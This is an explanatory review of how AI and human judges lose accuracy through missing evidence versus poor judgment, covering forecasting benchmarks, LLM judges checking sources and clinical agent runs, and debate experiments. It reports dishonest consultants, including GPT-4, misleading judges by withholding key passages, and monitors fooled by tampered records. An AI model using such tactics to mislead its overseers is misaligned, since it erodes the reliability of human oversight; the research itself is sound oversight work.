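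The safest reader is a model whose training ended before the outcome was known. Running the stronger model without the record helps show what it already knows, but subtracting that score doesn't correct for this knowledge, because how much the record helps a reader depends on what the reader already knows. If the stronger model can cite a passage in the record that settles the question, a person can check that the judge had the same passage. Ana's employer could do this with the dates on pages 4 and 12 of the bridge report. The check works less well when the evidence consists of many small hints.

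### Copying an estimate the judge was given

Sometimes the evidence already includes someone else's estimate, and the simplest way to use the evidence is to repeat that estimate. ForecastBench is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems and people forecast real events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a probability. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, ForecastBench reports scores on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

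ForecastBench's market questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who submitted this price unchanged would have scored 70.93 as of August 11, 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Because the second group could have copied the price, their shortfall from 70.93 is a loss from judgment, equivalent to about 0.017 on the Brier score if they faced a typical mix of questions.

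For other forecasters, the comparison depends on which market price we use. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. It describes the market price as the one the forecasters were given, but the scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. A forecaster who saw only the old price could therefore score worse than the new one without making any error of judgment.

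On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than copying the price they were given. We can't be sure that all of these entries had the same evidence, because outside teams don't publish what information their systems had, and a system with web access could have looked up the latest price.

Copying the market price also gives a poor estimate of the best verdict, because the news may contain something the market has missed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news and, on a different set of market questions, did worse than the market price. But a combination of the system's forecasts and the market's did better than the market alone, so the system had therefore found evidence that the price didn't reflect.

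The copying score has to come from the same questions as the judge's score. On ForecastBench, a group of expert human forecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, but their published market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. The scale had shifted as the pool of resolved questions became harder. Comparing their August score with a copying score from April would have made them look worse than copiers.

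### When nobody recorded the evidence

In 2021 Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues published the bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which is intended to explain why one set of forecasts is better than another using only a list of probabilities and outcomes.

The model assumes that each question has a hidden value, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and that the event happens if the hidden value is above zero. The judge sees an imperfect reading of this value. Bias is a constant amount by which the readings are too high or too low. Information, written γ, is the part of the readings' variance that comes from the hidden value, and noise is the part that doesn't. The judge then reports whatever probability would be correct if the reading, Z, had no bias or noise:

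q = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

On questions where half of the events happen, an unbiased judge with information of 0.5 and noise of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.232. So does an unbiased judge with information of only 0.11 but no noise. Their reports are spread differently, though, with about two thirds of the second judge's falling between 36% and 64% and a third of the first judge's falling below 8% or above 92%. The model uses such differences, along with the outcomes, to estimate each component. Removing the first judge's noise would improve the score to 0.167. The second judge, who has no noise, can improve only by using more information.

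These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Real evidence may not follow a normal distribution. The model also assumes the same bias for every question, so if a judge is too high on politics and too low on sport, the model will tend to count those errors as noise. Asking an AI judge the same question several times doesn't measure all of the noise, because a misreading that recurs every time is still noise if it is unrelated to the outcome.

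In this model, "information" means information that the judge used. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on combining forecasts, illustrates the difference between having information and using it with an experiment in which 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. The students all saw the same photographs but could attend to different parts of them. In that paper's framework, the variance of calibrated forecasts measures how much information a forecaster used. The judge who reports 10% for every program has zero variance, as does someone who never saw a flag.

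The BIN model can therefore identify a loss from judgment only if we know from elsewhere that the evidence was the same. Turtel and colleagues knew that it was. They trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule, and then tested the copies on 965 new questions with the same background material.

The copy trained on the Brier score got a Brier score of 0.1648, and the one trained on the logarithmic score got 0.1653. The original model got 0.1861. According to the BIN analysis, copies with similar scores had different combinations of bias, information and noise. Since every copy read the same material, any difference in "information" must come from how much each one drew from that material or had learned in training.

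The figures also imply that the original model's score was at least 0.021 worse than it could have been, since the material and the model's background knowledge allowed a score of 0.1648 or better. Part of that gap may be prior loss, however. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and nobody had told the original model how rare they were. The trained copies had seen thousands of outcomes, and they gave low probabilities much more often than the original did.

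### Testing whether a judge changes its mind too much

Two tests from economics require neither a record nor a model of the evidence. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published one in 2021 for judges who report a probability several times as evidence arrives. An ideal judge who changes their mind a lot should also, on average, become much more certain.

Measure uncertainty by q(1 − q), which is highest at 50%. Belief movement is the squared change in the report from one stage to the next, and uncertainty reduction is the fall in q(1 − q). For a step from q to q′, a little algebra gives

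movement − reduction = (1 − 2q)(q′ − q)

An ideal judge can't predict the direction of their own next change, so q′ averages to q and the right-hand side averages to zero. Summed over all the steps, movement and uncertainty reduction must therefore be equal on average. If movement is greater than uncertainty reduction, reports tend to drift back toward 50%, which suggests the judge had gone too far. If movement is smaller, reports tend to keep going in the direction they have already moved, and the judge was probably too cautious.

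The judge from the last section starts at 50% and reads passages that each point the right way 70% of the time. Over two passages, an ideal judge's movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.069. A judge who treats each passage as 85% reliable averages 0.182 for movement but only 0.128 for uncertainty reduction.

The test can't detect the overreaction after one passage. The judge goes from 50% to either 85% or 15%, and since 1 − 2q is zero at the start, movement equals reduction whatever the judge reports. The test therefore needs at least two steps. A single judge's path through one case is still weak evidence, because even ideal judges sometimes change their minds and end up no more certain than when they started.

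The test doesn't require anyone to know which claims were true, which makes it attractive for AI outputs that nobody can check. But it assumes that the judge's starting belief is right on average for the cases in the sample. If a judge starts at 50% when 90% of the claims are true, the reports will tend to keep rising and the judge will seem to be updating too cautiously, though the fault may lie with whoever withheld the base rate. The test also can't detect a judge who ignores the evidence and reports 50% at every stage. That judge passes because the reports show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty.

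### Testing whether a different answer would have done better

Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin published the other test, the "no improving action switches" condition, in 2015. It requires knowing only the judge's choices, the outcomes and how bad each kind of mistake is. The test takes all the cases in which the judge made a particular choice and checks whether replacing it with some other single choice would have given a better total score. If so, the judge can't have been making ideal use of any evidence, because they could have done better by switching whenever they were about to make the original choice.

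In the parking-lot task, the participant who always salts fails, because it freezes on only 8% of nights and never salting would have cost less. The participant who reads the chart backwards also fails. The participant who salts only when the standard deviation is 5 does pass, because it freezes on 5.3% of the other nights, too rarely to justify salting on all of them. So the test detects what Wu and colleagues call optimization loss but misses belief loss. For probability reports graded by a strictly proper score, it amounts to a test of ordinary calibration.

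The test is easy to pass when verdicts are coarse, such as approve or reject. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, a judge passes as long as at least half of the approvals and at least half of the rejections are correct. A judge who is right about 60% of approvals and 55% of rejections would pass even if the evidence was enough to decide every case correctly. A judge can also seem to fail because we weigh mistakes differently than they do. For example, a reviewer who believes that missing a bug is ten times worse than a false alarm will reject many sound programs, and will seem to fail if we weigh the two mistakes equally.

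Neither test distinguishes evidence a judge ignored from evidence the judge never received. If Ben reports the same probabilities with page 12 as without it, his results on both tests stay the same. To find out whether he would use the page, someone has to give it to him and see whether his probabilities change.

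## Experiments that change what an AI judge is shown

In 2026 several researchers tested AI judges by having each judge assess the same items twice under the same prompt, once with a piece of evidence and once without it. This design suits AI judges better than people because a model that starts afresh each time doesn't remember its first verdict.

The change in the judge's score is the value of the evidence to that judge, which may differ from its value to an ideal reader. Let F be the smaller evidence set and G the larger one, and let JF and JG be the judge's loss from judgment with each. The improvement in the expected Brier score is

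gain = E[(pG − pF)²] + JF − JG

The first term is what an ideal reader would gain. The rest depends on how well this judge handles each set. For example, the overconfident judge of flagged programs had a loss from judgment of 0.005625. If learning each program's type leads this judge to report 90% and 60% for flagged programs, that loss rises to 0.01. The increase of 0.004375 is larger than the 0.00125 an ideal reader would gain, so the score gets worse by 0.003125.

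A gain of zero is hard to interpret because the evidence may be irrelevant or duplicate information the judge already had, or the judge may fail to detect it (as with the image judges that missed edits to a chart) or misuse it. A negative gain shows that the judge used the larger set of evidence badly, because an ideal reader never does worse on average with more evidence.

### The same judge with and without the source

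Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at a company called Hosho, ran the largest of these comparisons, on seven public datasets, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They call a judge "blind" if it sees an AI system's output without the material the output had to be consistent with, such as a source article, and "informed" if it sees both.

In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. A blind judge, which did not see the passages, checked this answer three times and found nothing wrong. When the same judge was given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The blind judge could not have seen this error, because without the passages the answer looks like a sensible refusal to guess.

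Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against a source document. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Blind judges, which did not see the document, scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and informed judges, which did, scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Seeing the document raised each judge's score by about 0.2, while judges given the same information differed by no more than about 0.02.

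The choice of judge mattered more on RAGTruth, the dataset that contains the house question. The judges had to quote the faulty text. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the faulty text they quoted with the share of their quoted text that was faulty.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 0.143 |
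| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 | 0.194 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 0.259 |

Opus, the strongest judge, did worse without the source than the mid-tier Gemini did with it. When both had the source to check the answer against, replacing Gemini with Opus added 0.140, almost as much as Gemini had gained from the source. Without the source, the same replacement added only 0.024.

Missing evidence can also lead a judge to flag correct statements as wrong. On a dataset of news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it also caught slightly fewer of the wrong ones than before. Anyone who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the article made Gemini a worse judge.

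### Material that helps and material that hurts

A judge may need only part of the source. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues showed Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the text. Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source.

That 98% overstates how well the short version worked. When the researchers removed those sentences and showed the judge everything else, recall was still 0.870, or 94% of the full figure. The difference is much clearer in the false complaints. The judge made 3.36 false complaints per error-free answer with the full source, 3.73 with the 11%, and nearly three times as many with the key sentences missing. Because of the rise to 3.73, the short version failed the test the researchers had set in advance.

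Recall is a poor guide because a judge can raise it by flagging more text, some of which happens to be wrong. This happened in a control where the judge received the source for a different question. Its recall rose from 0.607 to 0.761, but its false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Giving the judge a model answer seems an obvious way to help, and many developers already have one. Each article in the news dataset comes with a summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini this reference summary, the article, or both:

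| Evidence shown with the summary under review | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Showing the judge the reference as well as the article lowered its balanced accuracy by 0.151. The judge still had the article, so this drop came from its judgment, and the total loss from its judgment may be larger. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the summary with the reference because that was easier than checking it against the article. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated those facts as unsupported even when the article contained them.

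References helped when each question had only one right answer. In an exploratory test on factual questions, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a supporting passage and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the passage. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats it.

On the same questions, the judge scored 0.790 when shown only the answer, which was better than when it was also shown the question. Seeing the question may have led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark down anything different. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so this comparison is less clean than the others.

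### When a system acts on an uninformed judge's feedback

Developers often send a judge's complaints back to the AI system and have it revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained checkable constraints, such as a word limit. The model that wrote each response revised it after reading Gemini's feedback, and a program counted how many constraints the new version met. They then repeated the test on factual questions and arithmetic problems.

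| | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checking program's own report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Models met fewer constraints after revising with the blind judge's feedback than after revising without feedback. Those that received it fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while those that were only asked to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and edits aimed at something else broke the other 146. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

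This blind judge had not seen the instruction, which is an extreme case. A more realistic judge might see the user's request but not the formatting rules a developer set separately. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the same 300 responses, and the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, whereas it rose by about 6 with no feedback.

The results in the other two columns are less clear. On factual questions, the blind judge's feedback did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did worst by far, perhaps because a model with nothing new to check tends to change answers that were already right.

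The effect of informed feedback also depended on the judge. Informed feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of correct factual answers by 15.7 points, compared with 1.3 for Gemini's. On arithmetic, Haiku's informed feedback raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while Gemini's lowered it by 2. Both judges had the same evidence, so the difference comes from how they used it or from what they already knew. Blind feedback from Haiku lowered the results on all three tasks.

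Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running most of these tests, though in a private repository that outsiders can't check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. The broad contrasts between blind and informed judges mostly held up, but predictions about individual items did badly. For example, they estimated how much the source reduced uncertainty about each question's answer, and expected the source to help the judge most where the reduction was largest. The correlation was 0.02, partly because most questions were already at the top of the uncertainty scale.

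### Planting errors in medical work

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used a different kind of pairing, between correct and faulty runs by AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in electronic health records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, planting one error in each copy, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight judges then assessed the correct and faulty runs separately.

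The main measure is paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. Ghafouri took the measure from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which shows why the subtraction is needed. Mohammadi planted errors in the work of a customer-support agent, including four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors. It had received exactly the same text for the correct runs and flagged those just as often, so its flags didn't show any ability to detect the errors.

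Ghafouri's judges saw progressively more of each run. These are the averages for the six judges when the prompt told them to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when it changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the health record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
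| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judge the health record's responses raised Δ by 0.39 across all errors. The gain was larger, at 0.64, for misreported values, where the agent cites a test result that differs from the one in the record, because a judge without the record has nothing to compare the value with. The judge's instructions mattered much less. Ghafouri tried a general request for an assessment, a step-by-step check and a clinical safety checklist, and Δ differed by at most 0.10 between them when the evidence was the same.

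Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The judges still had the record, so this loss too came from their judgment. The agent's reasoning may have made the false value more believable, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction with the record but let it pass.

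When shown the whole run, the six judges scored between 0.67 and 0.81. Medical training didn't help, as MedGemma 27B scored 0.73 and its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

### Does the evidence matter more than the judge?

In Ghafouri's study, showing judges the full run instead of the final answer raised the average Δ by about 0.75, while the best and worst judges with the full run were only 0.14 apart. Kumar and colleagues conclude from their own results that what a judge sees limits its performance more than the choice of judge does. Both comparisons depend on the errors and judges the researchers chose.

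About three quarters of Ghafouri's planted errors leave the final answer unchanged. A judge that sees only that answer has an expected Δ of zero on these errors, however capable it is. With a smaller share of such errors, the evidence would have seemed less important.

Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lies. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 points on average when the evidence lay entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely inside. Some of the worst results came from translations from English into German and Russian, where showing the judge the English original lowered the share by 7 to 11 points.

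Other errors are hard to find even when the judge has all the information it needs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) gave judges the full transcript of a medical consultation and notes summarizing it, pairing each flawed note with a correct version. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact. When the note left out a fact, they scored it lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The transcript contained all the missing facts, so failing to catch the omissions was an error of judgment.

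Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the correct ones. The judge improved with the same evidence but still missed most omissions.

The range of judges matters as much as the choice of errors. Ghafouri's weakest judge was still fairly good. Mohammadi gave two models the full record of each run and told both to check every step. The model with 14 billion parameters had a Δ of 0.83. The other model, which had 8 billion parameters and came from a different family, flagged 397 of 400 runs and had a Δ of −0.01. Under that prompt, the evidence is useless to a judge like the second model, and replacing it with the first raises Δ by 0.84.

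Mohammadi also found a larger effect of instructions than Ghafouri did. On errors that left the reply unchanged, the larger model scored 1.00 when told to check every step and 0.69 when asked only whether the reply was right, though it could see every step both times.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that whether the judging method or the model affected accuracy more depended on which methods they included. They tested six methods with five models on 931 runs by AI agents operating phones. The methods differ in both the evidence and the instructions given to the model. The choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy, and the choice of model 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the choice of method explained 11% and the choice of model 49%.

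False evidence can also make a capable judge much less accurate. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In one condition they also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement from that line, so it wrongly described the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations without the record and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

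A judge with no reason to doubt an official record may be right to trust it over its own reading of two abstracts, so this is not necessarily poor judgment. But the judges did little better when the line stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. A warning that the record was incomplete brought catches back to 22, 23 and 17 for the first three judges, but only to 5 for Gemma. For those three, false alarms on standards still in force also returned to roughly their earlier level. They seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the texts and the record together, which would have made the best use of the evidence.

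Smaller models may be especially likely to rely too much on what they are given. According to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a small model graded proofs less accurately with a marking scheme than without one. It gave one flawed proof the full 7 marks in all 16 attempts, while the human grade was 2. Larger models did not have this problem.

Judges also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that they often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they already believe, and that changing the prompt helps only a little. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that added context is less likely to change a judge's verdict when the material being judged is of a familiar kind. Across all of that paper's experiments, some judges changed their verdicts much more readily than others, so the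 effect of a document can depend heavily on the judge.

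## Debates in which the judge depends on evidence the debaters reveal

When two debaters argue about a document that only they have read, they decide what the judge sees, whereas the researchers decided this in the last section's experiments. The judge's evidence grows with every passage the debaters quote. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the debaters may have left out the decisive passage, or the judge may have read it and missed its importance.

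Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues held one- and two-round debates on these questions and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. But their judges could skim the text for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspected that the debaters' short extracts had added little to what a judge could learn by skimming, so in 2023 they hid the text completely.

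### Stories the judge could not read

Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its undergraduate debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them right. Each debater had read the story and defended one answer, writing up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of verified quotations. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In a consultancy, a single expert took the place of the two debaters and had twice the space per round.

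The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Each further round costs 0.05, so it is worth having only if it will probably remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), even though they saw less of the story in debates. Debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average, while consultants revealed 5.8%. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still avoid the one passage that matters, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage. The judge also learns something when the opponent has no answer to a claim.

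Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the expert, again with human judges. The judges' accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as the human experts did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. The judges therefore saw less evidence, but the study was too small to show that their accuracy in GPT-4's debates differed from the 84% in human debates.

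Even someone who had read the whole story could probably have reached only about 92.5% accuracy, because some of the official answers were doubtful. Debaters rated roughly 10% of those answers as arguable and 3% as wrong or probably wrong. The 92.5% figure, which allows for rounding, gives each arguable answer a 50% chance of being right. The ceiling could be higher, since debaters may sometimes have guessed which answer was official even when they disagreed with it. The debate judges' accuracy was 8.5 points below 92.5%, and that gap includes the effects of both passages they never saw and passages they misjudged.

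Some judges did much better than others, and the two best were right in all 36 debates they judged. They probably had some luck, but they may also have used skill to get better evidence, because a good question can force a debater to quote the passage that matters.

### Why "bits per round" mixes evidence with judgment

Michael and colleagues report how much information each round conveyed. They divide the judge's final probability for the right answer by the starting probability and take the base-2 logarithm. Human debates averaged 0.09 bits per round, and the other three settings averaged 0.01 or less.

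This figure depends on what the judge did with the evidence. Suppose a judge who starts at 50% sees one randomly drawn passage that justifies 70% confidence. If the judge reports 70%, the expected gain is 0.12 bits. A judge who sees the same passage but stays at 50% gains nothing, and one who jumps to 90% has an expected gain of −0.10 bits.

In general, when the two answers are equally likely and the judge starts at 50%,

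expected gain = I(Y; F) − E[KL(pF ‖ q)]

with both terms on the right in bits. The first is the information in the transcript about which answer is right. The second is the loss from judgment. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the transcript was empty or that the judge misused a useful one.

The judges' accuracy shows which of these happened. A judge who is right 78% of the time must have received at least 0.24 bits per session, because that judge's choices alone would give an observer that much information. The last column of this table gives the minimum for each setting divided by its average number of rounds.

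| Setting | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score | Bits gained per round | Minimum supplied per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| AI debate | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In three of the four settings, the average judge would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and going home. The charge for extra rounds explains only part of this. Human consultancies averaged four rounds, so the charge was at most 0.20, and the judges' reports alone scored −1.04 or worse. Someone who copied each judge's choice and always reported 74% confidence in it would have scored −0.83. Judges therefore lost at least 0.2 bits per consultancy through poor judgment, mainly by being too sure of wrong answers. The same calculation for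 human debates gives at least 0.12 bits. (The 74% comes from the same 96 sessions, but that flatters the copying rule by only about 0.01 bits.)

These losses are minimums, because the copying rule corrects the judges' confidence but keeps all their choices, including any that a careful reader of the transcript would have reversed.

The calibration results agree. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Judges in all four settings were overconfident when their confidence was above 90%. Below that, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Because each setting has only 76 to 154 sessions, the calibration errors in the table are somewhat too high.

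### AI debaters and the gap to the full text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question but had AI models write all the debates, usually three rounds long. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The judges were AI models and 21 people. These are their accuracies:

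| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The 89% figure for humans with the full story comes from the people who originally tested the QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum because they kept only questions that all of those people had answered correctly, given enough time.

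A common summary is the share of the gap recovered, which compares the gain from a debate with the gain from reading everything:

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 62%

On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues put the share that debate recovers at 60%. Consultancy recovers 13% by the same formula. For human judges, debate recovers 97% if full-text accuracy is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%.

The share of the gap recovered is a reasonable measure of how well the whole procedure works, but not of how well the judge does, because the judge never had the full story. Suppose an ideal reader of the same transcripts would be right 80% of the time. Then 4.4 of the 16.9 points between the model judge and the full-text figure come from the judge's errors and 12.5 from missing evidence. If the ideal reader would be right 90% of the time, the judge's errors account for 14.4 points and missing evidence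 for 2.5. The share recovered is 62% in both cases. The full-text figure is also an imperfect benchmark, since it is one model's accuracy after reading a long story.

Several of the other tests show how the judge affects accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 4 points when it judged a transcript several times and the majority verdict was used. The transcript did not change, so at least those 4 points must be due to judgment. Showing the judge four earlier debates with their answers added about 6 points, although the judge could also learn from them something about how such debates usually go. When three models judged the same debates, GPT-4-Turbo was consistently the most accurate.

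GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds, though extra rounds would not make an ideal reader less accurate on average. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, yet remained more than 98% confident. If a judge gives the same answer a probability of 98% and then 2% on the same evidence, its average loss from judgment on the Brier score is at least 0.23, whichever answer is right.

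GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts as the human judges. It was overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident in debates, partly because the form they filled in did not allow answers above 95%. If the judges had rejected every debate on which they were less than 75% confident, they would have kept 65% of the questions and been right on 94% of those.

Human judges were less accurate when weaker models wrote the debates. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, likely in part because the stronger debaters quoted more verified text. More persuasive consultants, however, led to less accurate verdicts.

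Pooling human judges' verdicts raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This doesn't show how much of the original error was poor judgment because, as Khan and colleagues point out, pooling might have cancelled out either the judges' mistakes or those of the honest debaters, whose performance varied between debates.

Researchers kept using stories hidden from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the design as forcing the judge to decide only on the quality of the arguments. Yet when Khan and colleagues let the debaters present only quotations, the model judge did better than when it saw quotations with arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. The debaters may have chosen different quotations when they could not argue, so the comparison is not exact, but the quotations clearly accounted for much of the judge's accuracy.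 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise attributes debate's advantage on these questions to the passages it brings to the judge's attention.

### Two tables of errors

Both teams read the sessions in which human judges had chosen wrongly, and they tagged the causes by hand. One wrong verdict could have several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
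|---|---|---|
| Debates: judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Debates: false intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% |
| Debates: honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Debates: honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Consultancies: judge could not extract key evidence | 52% | 74% |

The first row comes closer than any other in either table to counting the judge's poor judgments. The third row mostly describes missing evidence, because the honest debater didn't use a decisive quotation from the story. That was the debater's mistake, and a perfect judge with the same transcript might still have chosen wrongly.

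Both teams list "cannot extract key evidence" among the judge's errors, but in these consultancies the judge never saw the evidence, and neither would a perfect reader of the transcript. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the cause more accurately as the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. The judge is at fault only if better questions would have brought the evidence out. Questions sometimes did, as when a judge asked to see more of the text around a quotation, but Khan and colleagues found that judges often asked for contrary evidence and didn't get it. Counting these cases as missing evidence instead of judge error makes missing evidence the most common cause of error in consultancies in both studies.

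The samples are too small for fine comparisons. The first study had about 24 wrong debate verdicts and the second about 57. The first study's 38% represents about nine debates, and its 95% interval runs from 21% to 57%, which includes the second study's 25%.

The taggers also knew the right answer, so hindsight bias could inflate the first row. They tagged only wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues report that judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, and immediately after changing their minds in another 8%. For consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%. They conclude that judges often stop too early. To fully support this conclusion, we would need to know how often judges stopped just as early and were right, because if a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, stopping then would not explain the errors.

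The scores are better evidence for their conclusion. A round of human debate gained judges 0.09 bits on average and carried a penalty of 0.05, so continuing usually raised their score. The first round probably gained more than later ones, though, and a well-calibrated judge who is 95% confident has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty left. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round acted as an extra penalty that the score didn't include.

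### Other documents and other beliefs

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues extended these experiments to nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Every AI judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate came second for three of the four judges, ahead of consultancy and answering without help. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than with the question alone, even though debates by the same debater model helped the other judges. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over answering without help.

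The gap in evidence between debaters and judges varied across the three tasks with hidden text. One task used ordinary Wikipedia articles, and Kenton and colleagues note that the judges probably already knew many of the facts. In another, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so an honest debater could quote the solution.

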